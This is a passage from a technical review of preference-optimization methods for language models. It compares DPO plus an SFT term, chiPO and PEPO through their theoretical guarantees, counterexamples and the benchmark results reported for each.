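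The setting in the first row gives weights of β = 0.004 and η = 0.007. Liu and colleagues used a similar η of 0.005 for their chat models, but the theory's value depends on the arbitrary choice of ι = 5. Since both weights shrink as 1/√N, their product, which is the weight on the SFT loss, shrinks as 1/N. Developers usually keep β fixed instead, so with β at 0.1 and a KL divergence of 1, the KL term stays at 0.1 however much data they collect.

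Theorists have since proved faster rates. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) reviews results in which the shortfall shrinks as 1/N when the data cover a single policy, but that shortfall is measured in KL-regularized value.

### From the worst case to the combined loss

The combined loss comes from the minimax objective, so the theorem applies to it only if both objectives lead to the same policy.

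The maximin and minimax policies can differ. Suppose the data never compare responses c and d, and the reference policy and the baseline both choose each half the time. The class contains two rewards that fit the data equally well. One gives c a reward of 1 and d a reward of 0, and the other reverses them. The maximin policy chooses each response half the time, so its expected reward is 0.5 under either one. In the minimax problem, one of the two rewards is fixed before the policy is chosen. With β at 0.5, the resulting policy gives the favored response 88% of the time, and its expected reward is only 0.12 if the other reward is the true one.

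Suppose the class also includes the average of the two rewards, which gives c and d a reward of 0.5 each. The best policy for this averaged reward gains less than the best policy for either of the others, so the minimax problem selects the averaged reward. The resulting policy splits its answers evenly, which is the same hedge the maximin policy made.

The general result is a minimax theorem. John von Neumann proved the first one in 1928 for two-player games, and Fan (1952), in *Minimax Theorems*, extended it to much broader settings. The version that Liu and colleagues use requires the reward class to be compact, which roughly means that it is bounded and contains its limits. The objective must also vary continuously with the reward and satisfy one condition on the policy side and another on the reward side.

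On the policy side, any mixture of two policies must score at least as well as the weighted average of their scores. This always holds, because average reward is linear in the policy and the KL penalty favors mixtures. The condition on the reward side is more demanding. For any two rewards r₁ and r₂ and any weight α between 0 and 1, the class must contain a third reward r₃ such that

φ(π, r₃) ≤ α · φ(π, r₁) + (1 − α) · φ(π, r₂) for every policy π,

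where φ is the maximin objective before either optimization. The same r₃ has to work for all policies. If the class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, one can take r₃ to be the weighted average of r₁ and r₂. The reward terms are then equal on both sides, and the logistic loss of an average is never higher than the average of the losses. Rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features satisfy this condition if the set of allowed weights is convex. Huang and colleagues object that language models do not have the required convexity.

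The example also shows why the proof needs the KL penalty. If β is zero and the average reward is still in the class, every policy is equally good for that reward, including one that always answers c. That policy gets no reward if the true reward favors d. When the maximin and minimax values are equal, the maximin policy must be an optimal policy for the minimax reward. Any positive β makes that optimal policy unique, so optimizing for the minimax reward gives the maximin policy.

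Liu and colleagues conclude that the minimax policy, which minimizes the combined loss among all policies that are optimal for some reward in the class, satisfies the same bound with the same η and β. The restriction to these policies matters because the bound assumes rewards between 0 and R, whereas the implicit rewards in ordinary DPO training are unbounded. For example, the solution (1, 0, 0) to the toy problem implies infinite reward gaps, so the theorem does not cover it.

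The theorem also uses exact averages over prompts and baseline responses, which developers must estimate from data. Zhan and colleagues calculate that estimating the baseline's average reward in their own method adds about √(log(1/δ)/N) to the bound. For 60,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, that is about 0.007, much smaller than the other terms.

### New prompts

Users do not ask the same mix of questions that a training set contains. Liu and colleagues extend the guarantee to a new prompt distribution by multiplying the bound by the largest ratio of any prompt's probability in the new distribution to its probability in the old one. If coding questions make up 5% of training prompts and 50% of actual use, with the same mix of questions within each category, the factor is 10. If users ask a type of question that never appears in training, the factor is infinite.

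This extension requires the comparison policy to be optimal for every prompt. The learned policy then cannot outperform it on any prompt, so giving some prompts ten times the weight can raise the average shortfall at most tenfold. With a weaker comparison policy, the learned policy might do better on some prompts and worse on others, and these differences could cancel out in the original average but not under a new mixture of prompts. However, the data must then cover the best possible policy, which is a much stronger requirement than covering a good one.

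To check whether their two chat benchmarks meet the condition on prompts, Liu and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding model to turn each prompt into a list of 1,536 numbers. They then plotted the prompts along the two directions in which the training prompts vary most, and the benchmark prompts fell in the same region as the training prompts. They take this as a sign that the condition approximately holds. The evidence is weak, because prompts that overlap in two dimensions can be far apart in the other 1,534, and the plot cannot put a limit on the ratio.

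## Does the guarantee hold for neural networks and for data from other models?

Liu and colleagues extend their guarantee to the combined loss by assuming, roughly, that the reward class contains the average of any two of its members. Huang and colleagues prove that without this condition, DPO plus SFT can fail on a problem where the maximin objective succeeds. Barla and colleagues argue that such bounds also require developers to know the distribution that produced the responses, which they rarely do when another company's model wrote them.

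### Two rewards that mirror each other

The core of Huang and colleagues' example is a single prompt with four responses. Think of s as a cautious answer, u and v as two confident answers that contradict each other, and w as a useless one. Labelers make n comparisons between responses drawn from the reference policy, and the reward class has only two members:

| | s | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
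| Reference probability | 1/2 | 1/(2n) | 1/(2n) | (n − 2)/(2n) |
| True reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mirrored reward | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two rewards differ only on u and v, so the data can tell them apart only if one of these rare responses appears. There are 2n responses in n comparisons, so the data miss both with probability (1 − 1/n)^(2n). This is 6.25% for two comparisons and 13.4% for a hundred. Huang and colleagues state a lower bound of 6%. (Their proof counts one response per comparison where there are two, but the bound survives the correction.)

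When the data don't include u or v, both rewards have the same DPO loss. Adding the SFT term doesn't break the tie, whatever its weight. The best policies for the two rewards are mirror images, so each recorded response, whether s or w, has the same probability under both. The two policies therefore have the same combined loss, and minimizing it may produce either one.

With n = 100 and β = 0.1, which is the value 1/√n that Liu and colleagues' theorem prescribes, the possible outcomes are:

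| Reward behind the policy | s | u | v | w | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.80 |
| Mirrored | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0.3% | 0.20 |
| Average of the two | 97% | 1% | 1% | 0.6% | 0.50 |

The policy for the mirrored reward earns a lower average true reward than the reference policy, which earns 0.26, and much less than always answering s, which earns 0.5. The data cover s very well, since it makes up half of all responses, so a method with a single-policy guarantee should come close to 0.5. Instead, the probability of s drops from 50% to 40%. Huang and colleagues point out that in this example DPO lowers the probability of every response in the data, both chosen and rejected. In the case of a tie, the SFT term does not prevent this.

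The maximin objective handles this problem because it scores each policy by the worse of the two rewards. A policy that favors u does badly under the mirrored reward, and one that favors v does badly under the true reward. The maximin policy, shown in the last row, answers s 97% of the time.

The average of the two rewards, shown in the last row, is missing from the class. It gives s, u and v a reward of 0.5 each and w a reward of 0, and it fits the data exactly as well as the other two. Its best policy makes s far more likely, which lowers the SFT loss on s from 0.91 to 0.03. If the class contained this average, minimizing the combined loss would select it and so make the safe choice.

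### How much force does the example have?

Huang and colleagues break the tie in the worst possible way. If a coin toss decided instead, the two outcomes would average 0.50, the same as always answering s. The guarantee would still fail, because it must hold with high probability and half of the tied cases would still end at 0.20.

The example doesn't need ties. If we lower the mirrored reward of v from 1 to 0.99 and leave the true reward alone, the best policy for the mirrored reward gains slightly less over the baseline, so the combined loss is strictly lower for that policy whenever the data miss u and v.

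The size of the class is a better reason for doubt. Each model in this class treats either u or v as certainly right, and none gives an intermediate probability, as language models easily can. Averaging the outputs of two reward networks also gives a single network about twice as wide, so a large network may come close to many of the averages that the theorem requires. Liu and colleagues mention Lipschitz functions, whose outputs change at no more than a fixed rate, as a class that meets the condition. The set of all such functions does meet it, but the networks of one architecture are only a small part of that set.

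The condition is harder to meet with the combined loss, because the loss is minimized over policies. Averaging two rewards corresponds to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities that their best policies give each response, then rescaling so that the results sum to one. A language model writes one token at a time, and it cannot in general produce this mixture by averaging the two models' next-token scores, because the correct scores also depend on how much the two models agree on every possible continuation. So, strictly speaking, the condition almost certainly fails for any real language model.

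However, the condition is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. The minimax and maximin policies can coincide on a given dataset even if the class is not convex. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues measure how far apart the two policies are for a trained network. Huang and colleagues write that DPO plus SFT is "insufficient to mitigate overoptimization". This is true of what one can prove for arbitrary model classes, but the example is weak evidence about models with billions of parameters.

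The example also changes with n. As the dataset grows, u and v become rarer, so there is always a fair chance that the data miss them. In any fixed problem, they would eventually appear in the data. The proposition therefore shows that no number of comparisons is large enough for every problem, but it does not show that the method never learns.

When β is above 1/(2 log n), which is 0.045 for 60,000 comparisons, the penalty limits the policy's bet on v. Huang and colleagues cover this case by adding a second prompt, for which one response is slightly better than the rest. A large β keeps the policy from moving far enough toward that response, and the resulting shortfall is at least log 2/(16 log n), or 0.004 for 60,000 comparisons. The shortfall would remain even if the class contained the average reward, so this half of the proposition shows a problem with heavy KL penalties and has little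 to do with convexity.

Huang and colleagues find it surprising that XPO, which reverses the sign of the supervised term to encourage exploration, has a guarantee without any convexity condition. The reason is that an optimistic method maximizes the value over both the reward and the policy, and the order of two maximizations can always be swapped. A pessimistic method maximizes over the policy but minimizes over the reward, so swapping the order requires a minimax theorem.

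### χPO makes rare responses expensive

Huang and colleagues propose a different form of pessimism that needs no minimax theorem. The logarithm in the DPO loss comes from the KL penalty, so a different penalty produces a different loss. They add the χ² divergence to the KL divergence and weight both by β. The χ² divergence is half the average of (π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. Maximizing reward minus this combined penalty gives a policy that satisfies

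r(x,a) = β · φ(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + a constant for each prompt, with φ(z) = z + log z.

The constant cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses, just as β log Z does in DPO. The result is χPO, whose loss is the average of

−log σ(βφ(π(chosen|x)/π_ref(chosen|x)) − βφ(π(rejected|x)/π_ref(rejected|x))).

The method only replaces log z with z + log z and clips the difference inside σ to between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible reward. The logarithm is needed because, with the χ² penalty alone, the best policy can give some responses zero probability, and the formula for the reward then no longer holds. Huang and colleagues get the same guarantee for any positive weight on the logarithm up to 1.

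The extra z matters little for small changes in probability but dominates for large ones. If a policy makes a response 1,000 times as likely as the reference policy does, log z is 6.9 and z + log z is 1,007. With β = 0.1, the implied reward is about 0.7 under DPO and about 101 under χPO, so rewards between 0 and 1 could not produce such a policy under χPO. More generally, rewards between 0 and R can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most 1 + R/β under χPO and e^(R/β) under a KL penalty. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

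In the example with mirrored rewards, χPO is no better at finding the true reward, because it also fits the data by maximum likelihood and both rewards fit equally well. But if it ends up with the mirrored reward, its policy still answers s 93% of the time and v only 3%, for an average true reward of 0.47. If it happens to end up with the true reward, its average is only 0.50, compared with 0.80 for the policy with the KL penalty.

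### Why χ² tracks reward error and KL does not

A reward model that is accurate on the responses of the reference policy π_ref can be less accurate on those of a trained policy π, depending on the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for each response. Let K be the average of π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) over responses drawn from π. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error on π's responses is at most √K times the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. K equals one plus twice the χ² divergence, so a χ² penalty also penalizes K, which limits how much reward errors can grow.

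In the proof, an error of size ε on the data can inflate the learned policy's apparent reward by about √K · ε, while the penalty subtracts about βK/2. The net gain is at most ε²/(2β), however large K is, so the data don't need to cover the learned policy.

The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. For n = 100, a policy that always answers v has a KL divergence of log 200, or 5.3, and a χ² divergence of 99.5. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty is 0.53, which is less than the reward of 1 that the policy gets under the mirrored reward. The χ² penalty is about 10.

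Huang and colleagues' theorem states that, up to constant factors, χPO falls short of any comparison policy by at most

V · e^(2R) · √(K log(|Π|/δ)/n) + βK + V² · e^(4R) · log(|Π|/δ)/(βn).

Here K is computed for the comparison policy, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, V is an upper limit on the size of the implicit reward gaps, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If developers knew K, they could choose β to make the whole bound proportional to √(K/n); otherwise it is proportional to K/√n. In the example, the policy that always answers s has K = 2, so χPO's performance comes within a constant times 1/√n of that policy's.

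The theorem assumes that the class contains the best policy for the true reward under the combined penalty, but it doesn't require convexity, which is an advantage over the bound for the combined loss. However, K is an average of density ratios and can be far larger than the coverage coefficient C in Liu and colleagues' theorem. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier guarantees use tighter coverage measures, which their own technique doesn't appear able to use. So χPO's guarantee covers more kinds of model, but the bound may be looser for any one of them.

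*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to datasets with corrupted labels. It replaces the logarithmic loss, which DPO and the combined loss both use, with the squared error between the predicted probability and the label. A single wrong label can make the logarithmic loss arbitrarily large, but the squared error can't exceed 1.

Dropping the Bradley-Terry model does more damage to the guarantee. If people can prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, no reward explains their choices, and the natural target is a policy that no other policy beats. Huang and colleagues construct two such problems in which the data cover the target well. On at least one of them, every method that learns from a fixed dataset misses the target by an average of at least 1/8, measured by how exploitable the learned policy is, whatever penalty the method uses.

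### Must developers know who wrote the responses?

The responses in UltraFeedback came from a pool of language models that included GPT-4, but the reference model that Liu and colleagues trained on them was a fine-tuned version of the much smaller Mistral 7B. Barla and colleagues argue that χPO and DPO plus SFT both lose their guarantees in this situation, because they rely on knowing, exactly or approximately, the distribution that produced the data, π_data.

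χPO's guarantee doesn't cover data from other models, because its theorem assumes that both responses in every pair came from the reference policy. Zhou and colleagues keep that assumption. The penalty is large for responses that are rare under the reference policy, but the reward is uncertain for responses that are rare in the data. When another model wrote the data, a response can be common under the reference policy and absent from every comparison. The policy can then choose it with almost no penalty. Using π/π_data in the penalty, where π_data is the model that wrote the data, would solve this, but developers can't compute the probabilities that a proprietary model assigned to its text. They could instead fine-tune the reference model on the dataset's responses first, as Rafailov and colleagues suggest for DPO, which would make the assumption approximately true.

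The case against RPO is much weaker. Its supervised term uses only the probabilities of the model in training, so developers just need samples from the baseline, and the chosen responses in the dataset are such samples. The loss doesn't require the probability that GPT-4 or any other source gave to a response. The theorem doesn't assume that the data came from the reference policy either. Its coverage coefficient measures error under whatever distribution produced the pairs.

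Barla and colleagues consider using the chosen responses as the baseline, but object that the coverage assumption then "implies knowledge" of π_data. This confuses making an assumption about a distribution with being able to compute it. The data can cover the baseline even if no one can compute either distribution. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) states a similar bound for plain DPO, with coverage measured against whatever policy wrote the responses.

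The objection does apply if developers use the initial model's own responses as the baseline, an option Liu and colleagues mention. A dataset written by stronger models may contain few responses like the initial model's, so C could be very large.

Data from other models also cause a difficulty that Barla and colleagues don't raise. The bound for RPO is smaller for comparison policies that the data cover and that stay close to the reference policy. The same policies tend to meet both conditions when the reference model wrote the data. But if GPT-4 wrote the data, the policies covered best write like GPT-4 and may be far from a small reference model, which would make the KL term in the bound large.

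### PEPO requires several models to agree

Barla and colleagues' own method, PEPO, gets its pessimism from disagreement between models. It splits the comparisons into L separate subsets and trains one policy on each. To save memory, the policies share one underlying model and differ only in small sets of added weights. The training loss is the DPO loss with a positive number λ added to the margin inside σ, so a smaller reward gap accounts for a given win rate. In the theory, a response that won 62 of 100 comparisons counts as having won 62 of 102. In practice, λ is a tunable setting, and Barla and colleagues found that it made little difference.

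PEPO then gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of the L policies assigns to it, after a correction for the arbitrary level of each policy's rewards. Suppose two policies trained on the toy problem give (a, b, c) the probabilities (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0.9, 0, 0.1). Without the correction, the minimum is (0.5, 0, 0.1), which rescales to 83% for a and 17% for c. A response becomes likely only if every policy gives it a high probability. But the minimum offers no protection if all the policies overrate c in the same way, which could easily happen because they all start from the same model and may all lack data on c.

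PEPO corrects for reward levels by averaging over responses to the same prompt in the other subsets. So, like RPO with the chosen responses as its baseline, it uses samples from π_data but does not need to know π_data itself.

Rescaling exactly would require a sum over all possible texts. PEPO avoids this by drawing a response from one of the policies and accepting it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's probability. In the small example, this takes 1.7 attempts on average. It can take far more when the policies disagree about long texts, so Barla and colleagues apply the minimum one token at a time in their large experiments. This is faster, but the resulting distribution differs from the one in their theorem.

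### Comparing how the bounds depend on coverage

PEPO's guarantee is for the tabular setting, where there are finite numbers of prompts (X) and responses (A) and the method learns about each one separately. Rewards in this setting form a convex class, so Huang and colleagues' counterexample doesn't affect the combined loss. Barla and colleagues compare how many comparisons each method needs to reduce the shortfall to ε. In the table, K is again the comparison policy's average density ratio, now measured against π_data. The entries omit logarithmic factors and the dependence on the reward range.

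| Method | Comparisons needed, according to Barla and colleagues | Power of K with a tighter bound on C |
|---|---|---|
| DPO plus SFT | K⁴ · XA/ε² | 2 |
| χPO, with K unknown | K² · XA/ε² | 2 |
| PEPO | K · XA²/ε² | 1 |

The fourth power for DPO plus SFT comes from substituting K for the coefficient C in Liu and colleagues' theorem. But when the baseline is the data distribution, as in the case Barla and colleagues consider, the Cauchy-Schwarz argument used for χPO shows that C is at most √K. The theorem's C² is then at most K, and the number of comparisons grows with K². So DPO plus SFT and χPO depend on coverage in the same way. If K were known, tuning would reduce both to the first power.

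PEPO improves on the others by achieving the first power of K without knowing K, but its bound has a factor of A² where theirs have A. If the data distribution gives every response the same probability, K can't exceed A, so PEPO's better dependence on K never makes up for the extra factor of A. PEPO does better when some useful responses are very rare in the data. It also depends less on the range of rewards, with a factor of e^R, compared with e^(4R) for DPO plus SFT as published, or roughly e^(2R) with the exact slope of σ. PEPO's theorem measures the shortfall in KL-regularized value, whereas the other two measure it in plain reward.

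We can learn little about a language model from these tabular figures, because A is then the number of possible texts. The theorem also sets the number of policies at L = 3.5 · log(XA²/δ), rounded up. For one prompt and δ = 0.05, L is 21 with four possible responses and more than 1,500 with the 10^94 possible responses of twenty tokens. Barla and colleagues got stable training with two or three policies, and on two of their models a larger number made the results worse, because each policy then had less data.

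PEPO also produces L separate policies instead of a single set of weights. Developers have to run all of them to generate text, and they can't use the result as the starting point for further training. Barla and colleagues therefore recommend PEPO only as the last step of training.

They list as an open problem a DPO-like method that works for general policy classes, doesn't require knowledge of π_data, and needs only single-policy coverage. RPO with the chosen responses as its baseline already seems to do this for convex reward classes. The problem remains open for neural networks trained on text that other models wrote, which is the case that matters most in practice.

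## Does the combined loss beat preference optimization alone?

The theory doesn't settle whether an SFT term improves a real language model, so the case for using one rests largely on experiments, whose results vary widely. In one study, the term raised accuracy on grade-school math by 11 percentage points. On chat benchmarks it has often changed scores by only a point or two, and in a 2026 comparison it left two models worse than they were before preference training.

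### The first chat experiments

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two chat models, one from the Mistral family and one from Google's Gemma family. They trained the Mistral model on UltraFeedback and the Gemma model on Argilla-DPO-Mix-7K, a much smaller mixture of public preference datasets. For each model, they ran DPO and RPO from the same starting point with the same β, batch size and learning rate, so the two runs differed only in the SFT term.

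The trained models answered 200 held-out prompts, and GPT-4 was used to judge which answer was better. After verdicts judged flawed were discarded, 150 remained for each pair of models. RPO won 56% of these with the Mistral model and 54% with the Gemma model.

A sample of 150 is too small to establish such a lead. If the two models were equally good, the win rate would have a standard error of 50%/√150, or 4.1 points. Chance would then produce a result at least as lopsided as 56% about one time in seven. The 95% confidence interval is 48% to 64% for the Mistral model and 46% to 62% for the Gemma model. Pooling the two gives 55%, with an interval of 49% to 61%. An 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 56% would require about 540 verdicts.

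Liu and colleagues also used two public benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. AlpacaEval has 805 questions and measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4's own. Its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | 21.15 | 23.28 | 15.36 | 15.51 |
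| AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected (%) | 17.27 | 21.01 | 13.69 | 13.85 |
| MT-Bench | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |

RPO leads in every row, but on the length-controlled measure the lead is 2.13 points for one model and 0.15 for the other. Xie and colleagues warned that repeated training runs can differ by three or four points on this measure, and Liu and colleagues list only one random seed. The developers of the Mistral model had also released their own DPO version, trained from the same starting point on the same dataset, which scored 13.20%, about 8 points below Liu and colleagues' DPO run. Ordinary training choices evidently affected the score more than the SFT term did.

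GPT-4 judged all the evaluations and had also labeled the pairs in UltraFeedback, so the scores on that dataset measure how well each model learned GPT-4's preferences. That is suitable for testing the theory, where the "true" reward is whatever explains the labels, but it doesn't measure which answers people would prefer.

The clearest gain was on GSM8K, a set of math problems that can be scored without a judge. In separate runs with the Gemma model, RPO solved 49.9% of the 1,319 test problems, compared with 45.3% for DPO and 45.4% for the model before preference training. RPO's 4.6-point lead over DPO is more than twice its standard error. Results on other tests were mixed. RPO led DPO by 3.4 points on the easy questions of the ARC science test and trailed by 0.2 points on the hard ones. Both methods solved 54.2% of MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, but RPO was 2.4 points ahead on a version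 with stricter checks.

### Learning from correct and incorrect solutions

Pang and colleagues found a much larger effect on GSM8K with their Llama 2 model. In each round, they built 55,000 to 60,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from about 7,500 training problems. They repeated the experiment on ARC-Challenge, the hard part of the science test, and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives accuracy in percent. Only the last row shows the model after more than one round of preference training.

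| | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO plus SFT | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO plus SFT, final round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

On GSM8K, the combined loss beat DPO by 11.3 points and imitation alone by 7.9, far more than sampling error can explain. On ARC-Challenge, its lead over SFT followed by DPO was 1.3 points, which is within the sampling error for 1,172 questions. On MATH, the combined loss easily beat DPO, which had not improved the starting model, but its 0.9-point lead over imitation alone could be chance.

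Imitation alone raised the starting model's accuracy by 9.6 points on GSM8K, 4.3 on MATH and 2.0 on ARC-Challenge. Adding the SFT term to DPO raised accuracy by 11.3, 5.3 and 2.0 points on the same tasks. The term improved DPO about as much as imitation improved the starting model, so the benefits of the two losses were roughly additive.

The evidence covers only three tasks, but it suggests a simpler explanation than pessimism: correct solutions are good training data, and the combined loss keeps training the model on them. Both explanations could be true. When DPO followed SFT on MATH, accuracy fell to 10.5%, below the starting model's 12.5%, which does look like harm from unchecked preference training. To separate the explanations, one could train the model to imitate a baseline whose answers are mediocre but well covered by the comparisons. If the pessimism explanation is right, this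 should still protect the model, even though it should learn little from imitating mediocre answers.

Pang and colleagues repeated the procedure with new solutions from the updated model. GSM8K accuracy rose from 73.1% to 78.0%, 81.1% and then 81.6%. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round achieved only 74.8%, so a second round improved accuracy more than extra pairs from the original model. When they sampled 32 solutions per problem and took the most common answer, the final model reached 88.7% and the starting model 70.7%. They did not run later rounds with plain DPO, so their results don't show how much the SFT term adds in those rounds.

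### One stage or two

SFT followed by DPO used the same solutions and both losses, but it scored 12.8 points lower on GSM8K than joint training. During the DPO stage, the model lost about half of what it had gained from SFT. Joint training scored 73.1% with or without a prior SFT stage, so its advantage came from continuing to imitate the solutions while learning from the comparisons.

*Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) argues that this is a general weakness of sequential training, because the model drifts toward whichever objective comes last. It proposes two procedures that alternate between SFT and DPO updates. One provably converges to any desired trade-off between the two losses, and the other chooses the next update based on how training is going.

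Part of the weakness of sequential training may come from how developers run the SFT stage. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) lowered the SFT learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for a Llama 3 model and to 1 × 10⁻⁶ for a Mistral model, with the DPO settings unchanged. The SFT models improved moderately, and the models after DPO improved much more. A comparison that tunes the joint run but not the SFT stage can therefore make sequential training look worse than it is. Poor SFT tuning probably does not explain Pang and colleagues' result, because their SFT model was a good starting point for the combined loss.

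When other models wrote the preference data, sequential training has the further advantage of moving the reference policy toward that data before DPO begins, which a joint loss cannot do. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) compared SFT followed by DPO with DPO alone and with MPO, the mixture of losses that includes an SFT term, on models that handle images. SFT followed by DPO was the most stable and ended with the lowest loss and the highest accuracy on preference pairs. The low final loss is weak evidence, because DPO measures its loss relative to the reference policy and the two-stage run had a different one. In the same experiments, the effect of the SFT loss depended on the task, and the SFT loss could cause overfitting on simple examples.

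### New tests on chat data

Pang and colleagues cautioned that their results might not apply to chat, where questions often have no single best answer, or to responses written by other models. In 2026, two research groups tested the combined loss on UltraFeedback, which includes both.

In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried SFT weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They stopped at 0.5 because, at that weight, the SFT term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss starts at 0.69, so the unweighted SFT loss must have been about 1.4, which is plausible for an average per token but not for a sum over a whole response. The best weight was 0.03, at which the SFT term made up about 6% of the initial loss.

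| | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected (%) | Chosen response likelier than rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 | 55.9 |
| DPO plus SFT, weight 0.03 | 26.1 | 21.9 | 56.3 |
| HyPO | 28.8 | 28.5 | 60.4 |

The gain of 1.8 points is close to the 2.1 points that Liu and colleagues reported for their Mistral model. But Yuan and colleagues chose the weight that scored best on AlpacaEval 2.0, the same test they used to report the gain. If repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five equally good runs would beat their average by about 1.7 points by chance. The uncorrected win rate did not change.

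HyPO, their own method, changes the DPO loss on pairs where the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. On these pairs, DPO's learning signal can fade while the policy still favors the rejected response, so HyPO treats the reference as neutral. Without an SFT term, HyPO scored 4.5 points higher than DPO, which suggests that, for this model and dataset, the misleading reference hurt DPO more than the lack of an SFT term did.

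The combined loss did badly in the other test. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trained three models on UltraFeedback for one pass each. The last two columns show the average change in points across seven tests of knowledge and common sense.

| | AlpacaEval 2.0 before training (%) | With DPO (%) | With DPO plus SFT (%) | Other tests, DPO | Other tests, DPO plus SFT |
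|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.17 | 23.66 | 20.11 | −2.80 | +3.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.84 | 21.72 | 4.12 | −3.25 | +0.53 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 4.50 | 8.96 | 2.69 | −1.58 | −4.89 |

On length-controlled AlpacaEval, the combined loss scored lower than DPO on all three models, and the Llama and OLMo models finished below their starting scores. The combined loss preserved or improved general knowledge better than DPO on the Mistral and Llama models. A developer who cared mainly about general knowledge might accept the Mistral result, but would be unlikely to accept the Llama result, because that model lost more than three quarters of its AlpacaEval score.

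The Llama result looks like a failed training run. Im and colleagues also measured how often each policy's implicit reward ranked the chosen response above the rejected one on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. For the Llama model, this was 74.7% with DPO and 37.7% with DPO plus SFT, well below the 50% expected by chance. The model trained with the combined loss had learned to rank the rejected response higher in most pairs, which can happen when the supervised loss overwhelms the preference loss.

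The size of the SFT weight is the most likely cause. Im and colleagues chose their settings by the score on an earlier version of AlpacaEval, where the Llama model reached 91.67% with DPO and 76.43% with the combined loss. A tiny SFT weight makes the combined loss almost the same as DPO, so a search that included one, with the same settings otherwise, should have found a score close to DPO's. Their comparison is good evidence that a poorly chosen SFT term can make a chat model much worse, but much weaker evidence about how a term as light as Yuan and colleagues' would have performed.

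Im and colleagues' remedy adds a penalty that keeps the total probability of the two responses in a pair, adjusted for length, near its starting value, without unconditionally pushing up the chosen response. With this penalty, the three models scored 25.48%, 24.97% and 9.88%, all higher than with DPO. These scores are consistent with the idea that DPO's only problem is that probability shifts to responses outside the data, in which case holding the total steady would be enough to fix it.

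### What separates large gains from small ones

An SFT term might matter less when a task has few possible answers. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, a task with only two possible answers. SFT alone reached 89.87% accuracy, DPO alone 89.46%, and nine passes of SFT followed by DPO 90.05%. They ran each setting once and regard the differences as too small to interpret.

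The near-tie arises because there are only two labels and the DPO loss in their study has no reference policy. Lowering the probability of the wrong label necessarily raises the probability of the right one, since there is no third response to gain it. If p is the probability of the right label, then σ(log p − log(1 − p)) = p, so with β at 1 their DPO loss is exactly the SFT loss. They used a β of 0.2, which changes the size of each example's gradient but not its direction. Feng and Yang didn't test the combined loss, but it would add little here.

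Chat is at the other extreme, with endless possible answers, yet the gains there have been small too. One reason may be that DPO already does much of the imitating. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, examined DPO when the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones come from the current policy. For small β, DPO's average step is then approximately

(β/2) · average of ∇ log π(chosen|x),

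plus a weak pull toward the reference. The push against rejected responses disappears because the average of ∇ log π over a policy's own responses is always zero: the probabilities must sum to one, so they cannot all rise together. What remains is the SFT step.

Pan and colleagues tested this on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, averaging three runs per setting. On UltraFeedback prompts, this kind of DPO scored 37.6% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 and plain SFT on the same chosen responses scored 35.8%, both up from 12.7%. With another dataset, the scores were 19.0% and 18.7%. Adding an SFT term to this kind of DPO would mostly repeat a signal the model already receives, although Pan and colleagues did not try it. The argument doesn't cover Pang and colleagues' math runs, because the rejected solutions in those runs were mostly the policy's mistakes rather than random samples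 from it, and they stayed fixed throughout each round.

Pan and colleagues also ranked five responses to each prompt with a reward model and varied which ones they used as the chosen and rejected responses in ordinary DPO. With the worst response as the rejected one, replacing a poor chosen response with the best one raised the UltraFeedback score from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they kept the best chosen response and varied the rejected one, the score stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. An SFT term puts still more weight on the chosen responses, so it should help most when they are good, not just better than a bad alternative. In GSM8K, a correct final number is strong evidence of a good solution. On ARC-Challenge, a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so some chosen solutions contain bad reasoning, which may be why imitation added less there.

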